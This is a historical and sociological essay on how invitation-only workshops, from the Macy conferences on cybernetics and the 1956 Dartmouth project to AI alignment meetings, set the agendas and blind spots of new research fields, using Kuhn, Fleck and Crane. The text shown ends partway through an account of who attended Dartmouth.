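# How invitation-only workshops shape the agendas and blind spots of young research fields, from cybernetics to AI alignment

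## What an invitation-only workshop can do to a young field

An invitation-only workshop is a meeting whose organisers choose who comes, either by writing to people directly or by selecting among applicants. Scientists often hold such meetings, and most leave little trace. Later writers credit a few small, early ones with starting or naming a field. These founding meetings include the Macy conferences for cybernetics in the 1940s, the Dartmouth summer project for artificial intelligence in 1956, and more recently several workshops on AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. If the credit is fair, a few dozen guests had a large say in a field's agenda, meaning which problems researchers thought worth working on and in what order. They may also have left the field with blind spots, which are questions that mattered to its own aims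 but were missing from its agenda.

The study of scientific communities itself began this way. In the late 1960s, few American sociologists took an interest in science. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale University, wanted more research on how scientific specialties grow, so he held a small conference in his office. In *How Scientists Communicate*, Diana Crane (1989) names among the guests herself, Susan Crawford, Gerald Zaltman and Nicholas Mullins, who later divided the growth of a specialty into stages. In their first studies, they asked very basic questions: whether scientists talked to one another about their research, and whether they formed anything like social groups or only read each other's papers.

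The International Conference on Machine Learning drew about 30,000 people in 2021. Anyone could register, and reviewers chose the papers without knowing who wrote them. Any four attendees could have stayed at home without changing what the field worked on, but if Crane and the three colleagues she names had done so, the sociology of research areas would have lost a good part of its workforce and perhaps its first set of questions.

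Numbers explain only part of the difference. Reviewers can judge a stranger's machine-learning paper because they largely agree on what a good result looks like, while researchers in a young field often have no such agreement.

### Fields without settled standards

Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian of science, described this condition in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm, in his narrower sense, is a concrete achievement that a community takes as its model, such as Newton's *Opticks*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm suggests new puzzles and ways to approach them, and sets the standard for a good solution. A pre-paradigmatic field has no such model. Its researchers do not yet agree on its basic problems, methods or standards of success, and rival schools spend much of their energy arguing over fundamentals.

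Kuhn's best example is electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, when there were nearly as many theories as important experimenters. One group treated attraction and the electricity that comes from rubbing as the basic phenomena, and put off studying conduction for as long as it could. Another thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, and had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion. Their belief in a fluid led several of this second group to try to bottle it, which produced the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did more than any other argument to win electricians over to his theory, though the theory never explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. The profession ignored those who held out. The Abbé Nollet had been the most influential electrician on the Continent, and by Franklin's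 account he lived to see himself almost the last of his school.

On this account, a small group has more influence before a field has a paradigm than it would have later. Without a paradigm, all the facts look about equally relevant, so researchers start with whatever is easiest to get, and an organiser who brings together particular people and results changes what that is. The people left out also have no common standard they can use to show that the organiser chose badly. Kuhn held that "personal and historical accident" always helps to form a scientific community's beliefs, and a guest list is one such accident.

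Kuhn's account also limits what a workshop can do. Franklin's theory won because it explained the Leyden jar, and a meeting could not have established it by vote. Kuhn rejected the idea, which some sociologists took from his book, that social and political factors settle scientific disputes. A workshop might help a school reach its decisive experiment sooner, or draw recruits away from a rival, but on Kuhn's view it could not make an unproductive theory productive. Specialist journals and societies have mostly appeared when a group first accepted a paradigm, whereas a founding meeting tends to come earlier, so a field can have a name, a budget and a yearly gathering before it has a result that everyone admires.

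Kuhn made an exception for fields such as biochemistry, which arose when mature specialties divided and recombined. The first members of molecular biology and artificial intelligence also came from established sciences and brought standards of proof and experiment with them. The label "pre-paradigmatic" therefore only partly fits such fields.

### Thought collectives and invisible colleges

In 1949, Kuhn read a neglected book by the Polish-Jewish microbiologist Ludwik Fleck. Fleck's central term was the thought collective, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwik Fleck* defines as a community of people who exchange ideas or keep up intellectual interaction. Such a group develops a thought style, a shared readiness to notice some things and overlook others. A collective can last for just one conversation. As people talk, each hearer attaches slightly different associations to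 what the last speaker said, and after enough rounds the group has a way of thinking that no member intended and whose origin no member can reconstruct.

The theory predicts that members of a closed group will grow more confident as they confirm one another's views. They will think an opponent has misunderstood the words. Problems from another style of thought will look unimportant or even senseless to them, and they will hardly notice that they have a style of their own. Fleck went further and held that accidents, such as which scientists happen to meet, decide which ideas a field pursues. He thought that if a rival idea about the cause of syphilis had won enough support, medicine would have arrived at a different and equally harmonious body of knowledge.

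Fleck drew much of his theory from one case, the development of the Wassermann blood test for syphilis, and nobody can rerun that history to check it. His view of truth is also stronger than the argument about workshops requires. If truth exists only within a thought style, nobody outside the style can say that its members missed something. A more modest test is to compare what a group worked on with what the same field later found it needed for its own purposes.

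Crane, the guest in Price's office, studied the same kind of group, which she called an invisible college, "a communication network of a subgroup of researchers within a research area", as Harvey (2012) quotes it in *Social Research Glossary*. Price had put the upper limit for such a group at about a hundred people, the most that personal contact can hold together. Crane used questionnaires and publication records to map the ties among 102 authors in mathematics and 221 in rural sociology. A few scientists in each area did much of the recruiting and influencing, so she suggested that agreement on a paradigm may begin in a small group and spread.

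Crane did not think closed groups were good for science. She contrasted the invisible college with the "school", whose members accept a leader's ideas uncritically and may found their own journal to escape outside referees. She expected a school to fragment knowledge and lose momentum, and a college to stay productive because it kept exchanging ideas with outsiders. Some closure was still necessary, since a group that takes up every outside idea never builds on its own results. In a 1969 study, Crane found that such groups were quite open: when scientists named their contacts, they chose people who had never published in the area as often as people who had. On her account, then, whether a workshop's guests keep listening to outsiders afterwards matters more than whether the workshop itself was closed.

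Harvey objects that research on invisible colleges shows that such groups exist and help knowledge grow, but explains neither why they form nor how they come to accept an idea as knowledge. It identifies the exchanges between fields that succeeded and misses those that failed or that nobody attempted. A blind spot is an exchange that nobody attempted, so a map of who talks to whom will not show it. Crane conceded something similar when she wrote that the early studies dealt much more with how scientists communicate than with what they communicate. She also called her own model highly speculative, though she thought later work had mostly confirmed it.

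### Five routes from a meeting to an agenda

These ideas suggest five ways a meeting could shape a field's later work. Each comes with a question to investigate in the historical record.

The simplest thing a workshop can do to a young field is name it. People use the name to judge whether their work belongs, and funders use it to understand what they are paying for. Fleck noticed that technical terms work as slogans as well as labels, and that mastering them gives a newcomer a sense of mission. It is worth finding out, for any founding meeting, who coined the name, when, and whose work it left out.

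Who is invited can matter even if nobody at the meeting changes their mind. Guests hear about unfinished work and meet future collaborators. Crane found that a scientist's position in the invisible college affected how much existing research they knew about and how quickly news reached them. People who aren't invited have to wait for the papers. Does their absence affect which problems the field takes up?

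A meeting can also establish a standard problem or experimental system. The Leyden jar gave the electricians such a problem, and success in explaining it counted for more than any general argument. A group that settles on one organism, puzzle or test can compare results and build on them. But the choice also favours problems on which the available people and tools can make visible progress, whether or not those are the right problems. One therefore has to ask what the standard problem made easy to ignore.

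A workshop can also influence which research gets funded, because funders who cannot judge a young field themselves may treat the workshop's list of priorities as expert advice. Fleck believed that steady support would produce more or less satisfying results almost regardless of the theory behind them. He pointed to the research that led to the Wassermann test, which the German government helped organise, and attributed the success of that research more to systematic work than to the truth of its starting ideas. If he was right, generous funding could make a poorly chosen agenda look well chosen afterwards, so the useful comparison is with lines of work that got no funding.

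Training passes a workshop's agenda on to newcomers who never met the original guests. Kuhn observed that students who learn a field from the same concrete models seldom disagree about its fundamentals later. Fleck wrote that popular accounts and textbooks drop the hedges in research papers, so the next generation learns one group's provisional judgement as fact. Summer schools, reading lists and fellowships that grow out of a workshop can have the same effects, and their content shows which of the guests' assumptions survived.

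### The guest list as an explanation

By Crane's account, Price invited sociologists who were already "beginning to work along these lines". They might have written their later studies of scientific networks without the conference, so those studies do not show that it changed anything. This is a selection effect, in which an apparent effect of a meeting really comes from who was invited. Every claim that a workshop founded a field faces this problem. The better an organiser is at spotting people who will matter to the field, the more influential the meeting will look, even if it has no effect on their work.

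Participants' memories can also mislead. Fleck compared what August Wassermann wrote at different times about the blood test named after him. The research had wandered, and some of its successes came from errors that cancelled out. Fifteen years later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wassermann remembered a straight path towards a goal. Participants in a founding meeting can easily make the same mistake, and their audience wants an origin story. Nobody commemorates meetings that led nowhere, so a list of famous workshops contains only those after which something happened.

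Drafts written before the meeting are often the best evidence. If a grant proposal or letter of invitation states the problem in the form the field later adopted, that framing did not originate at the meeting, though the meeting may still have spread it. If the wording changed between the proposal and the final report, minutes and letters may show who changed it.

Rejected applicants are a fairer comparison group for workshop attendees than scientists in general, because they also wanted to attend. Where organisers ranked applications, a researcher can compare applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected, and see whether their work later diverged. This comparison isn't possible when organisers invited guests by letter, because there is no ranked list of applicants.

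Sometimes a comparable meeting was held at about the same time with other guests. If both groups left with the same priorities, who was invited explains little about those priorities. Similarly, at least two investigators developed the Leyden jar separately in the early 1740s, so its invention didn't depend on any single circle. Nobody has randomised the founding of a field, although economists and others have run field experiments on ordinary scientific meetings and found natural experiments among them.

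### Whether AI alignment is pre-paradigmatic

Kuhn's term has become common in AI alignment. Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations (the search for a mathematical theory of agents and their goals), writes in *Pre-paradigmatic* that people often apply it to both agent foundations and alignment in general. Dovetail uses the term to mean that researchers share no generally accepted set of concepts, theories and methods, but adds that they broadly agree on the cluster of phenomena and problems for which they want a paradigm.

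In the early 2020s, an alignment researcher commenting on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much early discussion of alignment, disputed the description of the field as pre-paradigmatic. The researcher read widely inside and outside two overlapping communities: the rationalists, who gathered around LessWrong, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have funded much alignment research. Writers inside and outside these communities said the field needed fresh ideas, but the researcher reported that only those inside called the field as a whole pre-paradigmatic. The researcher suspected that the label was convenient. Some funders had said they wanted to support pre-paradigmatic research, which gave their grantees a reason never to leave that stage, and anyone who rejected all existing paradigms could ignore other people's papers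 and the policy proposals that followed from them.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) collects conflicting definitions of the term. Some require AI systems to act in accordance with human values, others with their designers' intended goals, and at least one would let application developers tune a model to the norms of their own users. The paper argues that using a single term hides disputes about values behind technical-sounding definitions. If so, Dovetail's qualification is too generous, because researchers do not agree even on the problem.

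In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026), of Durham University, disputes the problem more directly. LaCroix treats alignment as a question of governance: whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to align it. LaCroix borrows the principal-agent framework, which economists use to study one party acting on another's behalf. Kuhn expected young fields to borrow in this way, because a field that has facts but no theory must get its guiding beliefs from elsewhere, for example from another science.

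Less can be concluded from *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). It proposes enforceable rules for evidence, including that researchers register their studies in advance and keep their claims in proportion to their evidence. Psychologists began registering studies in advance long after their field had journals and textbooks, so a call for the practice does not prove that a field is immature. The proposal also builds on Nora Ammann's 2023 series of LessWrong posts about what counts as evidence and progress in alignment, so it is hardly independent of the community whose influence is in question.

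So the disagreement over basics is real and extends to university research, even if the commenter was right about who favoured the word. The charge about incentives is harder to assess, because it would take grant records to show whether funders lost interest in a line of work once its methods had settled. When a second forum participant gave agent foundations as an example of pre-paradigmatic research, the commenter replied that such work lacks the backing of machine-learning researchers at large but is paradigmatic among effective altruists and rationalists. If that is right, a workshop organiser who invites guests only from those two communities may get agreement quickly and mistake it for the agreement of the field.

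## The Macy conferences and cybernetics, 1946–1953

Between 1946 and 1953, the organisers of the Macy conferences brought mathematicians, engineers, physiologists, psychiatrists and anthropologists to ten meetings on what became cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Many later writers call these meetings the birthplace of the field, although after the last one the chairman could name very little that the participants agreed on.

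### From one talk in 1942 to ten conferences

The Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation in New York mainly supported medical research. In May 1942 Frank Fremont-Smith, who headed its medical office, held a small invitation-only meeting on "cerebral inhibition". The agenda had two topics, hypnotism and the conditioned reflex. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Coalescence of Cybernetics*, the talk that excited people was on a different subject, goal-directed behaviour. Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist, described ideas he had been developing with the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow.

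Scientists had long distrusted talk of purposes, because a purpose seems to let a future event cause a present one. Rosenblueth's answer was circular causality, in which a system acts, registers the result, and uses the gap between result and target to correct its next action, as a thermostat does with a boiler. This loop, called feedback, can explain apparently purposeful behaviour from the present and the immediate past alone. The anthropologist Margaret Mead later said that she was so absorbed in the talk that she didn't notice she had broken a tooth. Her husband Gregory Bateson, also an anthropologist, and the neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch saw uses for the idea in their own fields.

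Right after the 1942 meeting, McCulloch began pressing Fremont-Smith for a follow-up, and Bateson joined him as soon as the war ended. Fremont-Smith first planned to invite biologists, neurophysiologists and mathematicians, the people closest to McCulloch's work, and added social scientists on Bateson's recommendation. McCulloch and Bateson, who had both been guests at the earlier meeting, therefore had a large say in who came in 1946.

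The first conference, in March 1946, had 21 core members and one guest. The core group was meant to return each time, while more than forty guests attended over the years, most of them only once. Meetings lasted two days at first and three by the end. Speakers sketched a few ideas to start an argument, which was the main purpose of the meetings. *Awakening Cybernetics* (Pangaro and Temizel, 2022) describes the meetings as heavily curated and open only to selected, established researchers.

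Fremont-Smith hoped to unite the sciences, and he opened each conference by reminding participants that the new ideas needed a new common language. The historian Ronald Kline describes the ambition as a universal language of information, feedback and homeostasis (a system's tendency to keep itself steady) that could model anything from a cell to a society.

McCulloch chaired all ten conferences. *How We Became Posthuman* (Hayles, 1999) reports that by all accounts he kept considerable control over who spoke. Mead complained in a 1976 interview that McCulloch brought in people whom he "then kept from talking". Bateson added that McCulloch had a design for how the conversation would run over five years. When the interviewer asked what the design was, Bateson said "Who knows?", and Mead thought the design was more or less what happened.

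Nobody published proceedings of the first five conferences, so historians depend on participants' notes, a few summaries by McCulloch, and interviews given many years later. The collected transactions, *Cybernetics* (2016), with an introduction by Claus Pias, begin with 1949, although the subtitle gives the dates 1946–1953. Steve Joshua Heims collected much of the material on the early meetings in *The Cybernetics Group* (1991). He first tried to write about each participant's contributions, but the book did not cohere. He started again from the idea that elite groups set a field's priorities through their shared assumptions, and influence who gets funded and published. He used that idea to organise his evidence, so his history is not an independent test of it. *A Brief History of the BCL*, about a laboratory that one of the participants later ran, credits Heims with a broad knowledge of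 the sources but objects that he sometimes ties the group too closely to American Cold War politics.

### A name for the subject

The organisers used three titles for the first four conferences. The first conference was called "Feedback Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems in Biological and Social Systems", and the title of the second and third began with "Teleological Mechanisms". In October 1947 the organisers settled on "Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems".

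Heinz von Foerster, a physicist newly arrived from Vienna, presented a theory of memory at the sixth conference in March 1949. The group received the theory politely and made him editor of its proceedings, supposedly so that he could practise his English. He found the title unwieldy and suggested "cybernetics", the word Wiener had used for his book the year before. Everyone approved, and Wiener left the room to hide his tears. The American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary* of the conferences takes this story from von Foerster's reminiscences. The next conference, in March 1950, was the first to carry the name.

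The group took its name from a book after six of its ten meetings, mainly for convenience. The name still had consequences. Magazines such as *Time* began to present the "cybernetics group" as the vanguard of a coming fusion of man and machine. In 1950 Ralph Gerard, a neurophysiologist in the core group, protested against the publicity and the inflated claims. He thought that members who had once offered their ideas freely had become overconfident about them, much as Fleck would have predicted for people who meet repeatedly. The name also put off John McCarthy, who avoided it when he named the Dartmouth project on artificial intelligence.

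### Two concepts of information

"Information" became the group's most successful word, but the participants disagreed about what it meant. Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer, had published his theory of communication in 1948, two years before he first attended. Hayles explains his idea with an example adapted from Wiener. A bettor wants to tell a bookmaker which of 32 horses to back, using only yes-or-no answers. Each answer can halve the field, from 32 to 16, then 8, 4, 2 and 1, so five answers are enough, and the choice carries log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information.

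Usually some messages are likelier than others. A message with probability p then carries −log₂ p bits, so a rare message carries more than a common one. The average over all the messages from a source is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

If there are only four horses, and clients back them with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, those bets carry 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. The average is (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3) = 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits if all four horses were equally popular. An engineer can get the average bet down to 1.75 binary digits by giving the horses codes of 1, 2, 3 and 3 digits, with the shortest for the favourite.

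The formula contains only probabilities and nothing about what a message means. "It's raining" has the same value whether the hearer is in a windowless office or standing in the downpour. Hayles writes that Shannon and Wiener wanted this because they needed a quantity that stayed the same from one context to the next.

Donald MacKay, a British researcher, offered the group a different theory in 1951. He called Shannon's quantity selective information, because it measures a choice from a set of possible messages. He thought structural information, which indicates how to interpret the message, was also necessary. MacKay pictured selective information as choosing a folder from a file drawer, and structural information as adding drawers. If a joke falls flat and the speaker explains that it was a joke, the hearer learns which drawer to look in. MacKay wanted to measure structural information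 by the change it produces in the receiver's mind, so "It's raining" would have a different value in the office than in the street.

Hayles argues that Shannon's concept prevailed largely because people could calculate with it. Measuring MacKay's would require a mathematical model of how a message changes a mind. It would also require someone to observe that mind, and the observation would change the observer, who would need observing in turn. The electrical engineers who later wrote the American textbooks did not adopt MacKay's theory. Hayles considers this result neither arbitrary nor inevitable. MacKay's work remained basic to the British school of information theory, and as late as 1968 Nicolas Tzannes, an information theorist working for the US government, wrote to McCulloch about an attempt to make it workable.

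Her explanation is good, but it implies that the conferences had only a small effect on the outcome. Engineers would have preferred the measure they could compute even if the Macy group had never met. The organisers also did not exclude the alternative. The transactions for 1951 include a talk by MacKay and his appendix on terminology, and in 1953 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel spoke on how to measure semantic information.

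The conferences probably mattered more for the spread of Shannon's term "information" outside engineering. Bateson applied it to initiation rituals. Alex Bavelas, a psychologist who studied communication in small groups, arrived in 1948 as a follower of Gestalt and social psychology, and by 1951 he was working with concepts close to information theory. He is one of the few members whose approach visibly changed during the series, though he could have learned the theory elsewhere. Shannon was wary of such borrowing and told Bavelas that he did not see "too close a connection" between their two problems. John Stroud, of the US Naval Electronic Laboratory, had given the group a similar warning a year earlier. He said that "Mr. Shannon is perfectly justified in being as arbitrary as he wishes," provided his listeners remembered that he had been arbitrary. Hayles's larger complaint is that many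 people later forgot this.

### What the group turned away

In *The Mechanization of the Mind*, the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy divided the conference discussions into roughly 54 units and grouped them by topic. The largest group, 17 units, dealt with the brain and the computer as logic machines, which was McCulloch's interest. He and the mathematician Walter Pitts had published a model in 1943 in which simplified nerve cells carry out logic. For example, if cell C fires only when A and B both fire, its firing stands for "A and B are both true". Human and social communication took up 11 units, neuroses and other mental illness 7, and general epistemology 1. Dupuy admits that the categories are his own, so the counts are only a rough guide, but they fit how several outsiders to McCulloch's programme were treated.

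Gestalt psychology failed most dramatically. At the first conference, the psychologist Heinrich Klüver said that his field had no good model of how a brain perceives a form, or Gestalt. At the second, members could not agree on what "Gestalt" meant and decided to wait for Wolfgang Köhler, one of the school's founders. Köhler described perception as a continuous field, whereas McCulloch and Pitts thought of it as a code of separate signals. When he spoke in October 1947, they dismissed his account as theory without empirical basis. Molly Harrower, a psychologist who had trained with Köhler's colleague Kurt Koffka, threatened to resign over his reception. Her colleagues persuaded her to stay, but she had left by March 1949.

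Others still doubted McCulloch's model after she left. Hans-Lukas Teuber, another psychologist who was disappointed at how the group had treated Köhler, joined the core group and helped to edit its proceedings. A few weeks after Köhler's talk, Teuber wrote to McCulloch that a robot might learn to do countless things the nervous system does, but by quite different methods. "Your models remain models," he wrote. In 1950 Klüver objected that Köhler's and McCulloch's theories were both too abstract to explain how anyone sees. At the last conference, McCulloch himself reported strong arguments against the account he and Pitts had given of how nerve nets recognise shapes and chords. The group never answered Klüver's question of how people see, and it isn't clear that Köhler would have answered it for them. Experiments on perception might have helped more than either theory, but few members did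 them.

The psychoanalyst Erik Erikson spoke on child psychiatry in March 1947. Bateson and the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson wanted him in the core group, but others found his approach too loose and kept him out. Erikson was also uncomfortable with all the attention to machines. F. S. C. Northrop, the only philosopher in the core group and once McCulloch's teacher, proposed at the first conference that science could provide the basis for an ethics. He sensed that nobody was interested and rarely spoke again. Yet Northrop had himself favored the hard sciences, advising McCulloch to leave Gestalt psychology aside and keep to subjects such as neurophysiology and mathematics.

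Psychoanalysis got a regular hearing over the seven years of conferences but had almost no influence on the group's theories. Presentations by the psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie fill about a sixth of the published transcripts, more than anyone else's. He had started as a neurophysiologist, and McCulloch admired his 1930 paper, which traced neuroses to signals circulating in closed loops of nerve cells. At the conferences Kubie argued that mechanical models left out most of what he saw in his patients. Pitts could find no coherent theory in psychoanalysis, and Bateson thought it lacked objectivity. Kubie told critics in private letters that their objections revealed unconscious resistance, which did not help his cause. In 1953 McCulloch attacked Freud and his followers in a speech called "The Past of a Delusion". Kubie took the speech as a symptom and tried to arrange for some Boston psychoanalysts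 to meet McCulloch, "on a social pretext if necessary".

Kubie also opened the group's one explicit discussion of the observer, in 1949, by bringing up the observer's awkward role in psychoanalysis. Wiener added that measurement disturbs what scientists measure. At the same conference, Stroud described a gunner placed between a radar set and an anti-aircraft gun, and asked, "What kind of a machine have we put in the middle?" Fremont-Smith replied that the gunner was never only between two machines, because the person studying him was acting on him too. Stroud then compared the human observer to a noisy, erratic set of portable instruments that scientists had to use until they found something better.

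Dupuy counts this as a single unit of discussion. Hayles thinks the question came up more often in other forms, for example in MacKay's theory and in Kubie's claim that every statement about the world also reveals something about the speaker. She thinks the physical scientists avoided it because they associated it with psychoanalysis and could not quantify it.

The people who revived the question in the late 1960s had attended the Macy conferences. In July 1968 Bateson organised a conference on the consequences of including the observer in the system, and invited McCulloch. Von Foerster came to see the observer as the central issue of cybernetics. He distinguished first-order cybernetics, which studies systems from outside, from second-order cybernetics, which includes the person studying them, and this distinction became the subject of later histories such as *Second-order cybernetics* (2004).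 If a blind spot is something a field later finds it needed, the observer was one for this branch of cybernetics, though engineers who design control systems have mostly managed without it. A better guest list would hardly have helped, since Mead, Bateson and von Foerster were already members and even edited or shaped the programme.

No economist or political scientist attended any of the ten conferences, although at the first one Wiener and von Neumann both recommended their theories to people in those fields. Von Neumann had published a book on games and economic behaviour with the economist Oskar Morgenstern two years earlier. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage presented his theory of rational choice, which ranks options on a single scale of utility, and McCulloch objected that real decisions seldom fit on one scale. Economists had a large stake in that argument, but none were there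 to take part. Sociology was slightly better represented. At the suggestion of Paul Lazarsfeld, the one sociologist in the core group, Bateson arranged a separate meeting in September 1946, which Talcott Parsons and Robert Merton attended. Both later drew on ideas about systems in their work, but neither came to a main conference.

Genetics was missing for another reason. Von Neumann, who was interested in how a machine might reproduce itself, asked for a geneticist and chose Max Delbrück, a physicist turned biologist who already led a group studying viruses that infect bacteria. Delbrück came to the fifth conference, in the spring of 1948, with the expectation that he would join the core group. Mead and Bateson had given the whole first day to language. Delbrück never returned, and told Heims that the meeting was "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane."

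Delbrück said this in the 1960s, more than a decade after the event, and the American Society for Cybernetics suggests that time may have sharpened his annoyance. He had also attended only one conference, and its programme had little to do with his work. Other participants were critical too. In 1969 Fremont-Smith asked former participants for their opinions, probably hoping for praise. Savage replied that cybernetics had seemed to him "mostly baloney", though he had enjoyed the company. Gerard remembered constant tangents, and said they had frustrated him so much that he did not wish to attend later meetings. But the transactions list him as a speaker at the ninth of the ten conferences, which is a reason to treat all these recollections with some care.

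### Whether the conferences founded cybernetics

Cyberneticians tell more than one story about their field's origins. Stafford Beer, who applied cybernetics to management, said it began in Mexico, where eminent scientists on wartime assignments supposedly chose to discuss control because it was nobody's speciality. The usual story is that the field began with the ten Macy conferences. Whitaker (2003), in *The Macy Conferences*, calls much of that story mythology. He wrote the essay while assembling the American Society for Cybernetics' own history of the field, so his essay and the society's pages are not independent sources. He also had no obvious reason to belittle the conferences, since the society traces its subject back to them.

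Whitaker first argues that the main ideas of cybernetics predate the conferences. Rosenblueth's 1942 talk already contained feedback, circular causality and a mechanical account of purpose, and he, Wiener and Bigelow published it the following year. McCulloch and Pitts's model of nerve cells also dates from 1943. In Whitaker's view, the later conferences, which he calls a breeding ground for cybernetics, added a name and some notions from information theory but otherwise passed the ideas of 1942 on to a wider audience. Wiener and von Neumann, whom people now associate most closely with the series, were not at the 1942 meeting and stopped coming after the seventh conference.

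He also argues that the group never cohered. Core members tended to invite people they knew and who shared their outlook, so the same camps faced each other year after year. Most participants came from neurology and psychology. Participants continued to identify with their original disciplines, and none claimed to have become a "cybernetician". Teuber thought the discussions at the tenth conference were so rambling that he threatened to take his name off the volume if the others published them. They printed only the formal papers and McCulloch's summary of the earlier meetings. McCulloch wrote in the summary that their most notable agreement was that they had learned to know one another better and to "fight fair in our shirt sleeves".

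Some of this goes too far. Whitaker says that the core group never added a physical scientist, but von Foerster was a physicist. "Some notions from information theory" also understates the importance of the concept through which cybernetics spread to so many other subjects. *The Cybernetics "Thought Collective"*, from the University of Illinois Archives, applies Fleck's term to the group and traces its exchanges for three decades after the conferences, through letters, publications and two research centres, at Illinois and MIT. That is compatible with Whitaker's evidence, because Fleck's definition requires only that people keep exchanging ideas, which the Macy participants certainly did. It is much harder to find a method or a standard problem that they shared. Von Foerster described what they had in common as "an experiment with a set of conceptual models", and they often disagreed even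 about those models.

If Whitaker is right about the dates, some of the credit given to the ten invitation-only meetings belongs to a single earlier one, and the evidence for that meeting's influence is stronger. By 1946 Fremont-Smith was choosing guests for their interest in feedback, so their later work on feedback is weak evidence that the meetings influenced them. In 1942 he had gathered people to hear about hypnotism and reflexes. McCulloch was already working on the logic of nerve cells, and Fremont-Smith had followed research on homeostasis for a decade, but nothing on the agenda suggests that Bateson was invited for an interest in feedback. Bateson heard one unscheduled talk, left for the war in the Pacific, and asked for another meeting as soon as the war ended.

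## The Dartmouth summer project and artificial intelligence, 1956

Artificial intelligence got its name from a summer research project that the mathematician John McCarthy ran at Dartmouth College, in New Hampshire, in 1956. Fifty years later the college put up a plaque to mark the founding of a research discipline. Two participants, Ray Solomonoff and Trenchard More, took detailed notes that describe a less orderly event.

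### The proposal

McCarthy had heard that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had run a successful summer study on a defence problem. He thought several people working full time on intelligent machines might make similar progress, and he recruited three others to help him raise the money. Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard, had built a machine that imitated learning in networks of nerve cells. Nathaniel Rochester had helped design IBM's 701 computer, and Claude Shannon, of Bell Laboratories, had founded information theory. On 31 August 1955 they completed *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), in which they asked the Rockefeller Foundation to support a "2 month, 10 man study".

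Accounts differ on how much the organisers requested. In *The Dartmouth Conference*, McCarthy (1987) recalled $15,000, writing from memory without consulting any documents. The proposal's budget gives a total of $13,500, and the Rockefeller Archive Center reports the same sum. The budget items add up to only $13,000, so the organisers either left out a line or added wrongly. In November the Foundation offered $7,500 for five weeks. Robert Morison, its director of biological and medical research, told McCarthy that the new field was still "difficult to grasp very clearly" and that this suggested "a modest gamble". By McCarthy's account the money came in December, when most of the people he wanted already had plans for the summer.

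The organisers started from the conjecture that learning and every other part of intelligence could, in principle, be described exactly enough for a machine to imitate it. They listed seven topics. The first two were how to program computers and how to make them use language. The third was "neuron nets", or how to arrange simplified nerve cells so that they form concepts. The other four were how to measure the size of a calculation, how a machine might improve itself, how it might form abstractions, and whether creative thinking is ordinary thinking with some randomness added.

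The list favoured no single method, but McCarthy and colleagues did name what they saw as the major obstacle. They wrote that nobody knew how to write programs that took full advantage of existing computers, though they admitted that these machines might also be too slow and too small.

The organizers planned to send the proposal to possible participants, ask what each wanted to work on, and invite those they expected to contribute most, so everyone who came would already have read the conjecture and the topics.

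### The name

McCarthy and Shannon had been collecting papers since 1952 for a book, *Automata Studies*. Shannon wanted a modest title and ruled out any phrase that suggested machine intelligence. McCarthy found many of the papers "pedestrian", and few dealt with how to make machines behave intelligently. For the summer project's name, he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast" and chose "artificial intelligence". He vaguely remembered coming across the phrase before, but nobody has found an earlier use.

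In his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a book of essays edited by Brian Bloomfield, John McCarthy wrote that he had chosen the term "artificial intelligence" partly to escape association with cybernetics. Its concentration on analog feedback, which works with continuously varying quantities such as temperature, seemed misguided to him. He also wanted to avoid having either to accept Norbert Wiener "as a guru or having to argue with him."

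McCarthy wrote this more than thirty years after the event, and the proposal contains no criticism of cybernetics. The new name distanced the project from Wiener and his word "cybernetics", and Wiener was not on the organisers' list. But they welcomed others from the cybernetics group. Warren McCulloch, who had chaired the Macy conferences, came to Dartmouth. The organisers expected Julian Bigelow, who had worked out the theory of feedback with Wiener, to stay all summer.

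### Who came

On 26 May 1956 McCarthy sent the Foundation a list of eleven participants. In *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, Grace Solomonoff uses her late husband's notes and More's to work out who actually came. She admits that her account is a "Ray's eye view", but the two sets of notes can be checked against each other on attendance.

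| Participant | Planned stay | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| John McCarthy | Whole project | Stayed throughout |
| Ray Solomonoff | Whole project | Stayed almost throughout |
| Marvin Minsky | Whole project | Came for most of it |
| Julian Bigelow | Whole project | Came for part; led a discussion on 15 August |
| Donald MacKay | Whole project | Did not come |
| John Holland | Whole project | Did not come |
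| Claude Shannon | Four weeks | Came for part; heard Solomonoff's talk on 10 July |
| Nathaniel Rochester | Four weeks | Came for part; sent More in his place for three weeks |
| Oliver Selfridge | Four weeks | Came, for an unknown time |
| Allen Newell | First two weeks | Came for a few days |
| Herbert Simon | First two weeks | Came for a few days |

The project ran for about eight weeks, from 18 June to 17 August. Solomonoff listed twenty people who came at some point, many for a day or less. A typical session had three to eight people. Only McCarthy, More, Solomonoff and Tom Etter were there in the fifth week. Minsky is missing from More's record of that week, although Grace Solomonoff counts him among the three who stayed for the whole project.

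In *The Dartmouth Workshop* (2006), McCarthy explained that his ideas about expressing common sense in mathematical logic had been too ill formed to present that summer, and that he might have hoped for help if any logicians had been there. But More's attendance record shows that Abraham Robinson, one of the leading logicians of the time, was there with him on two days in July.

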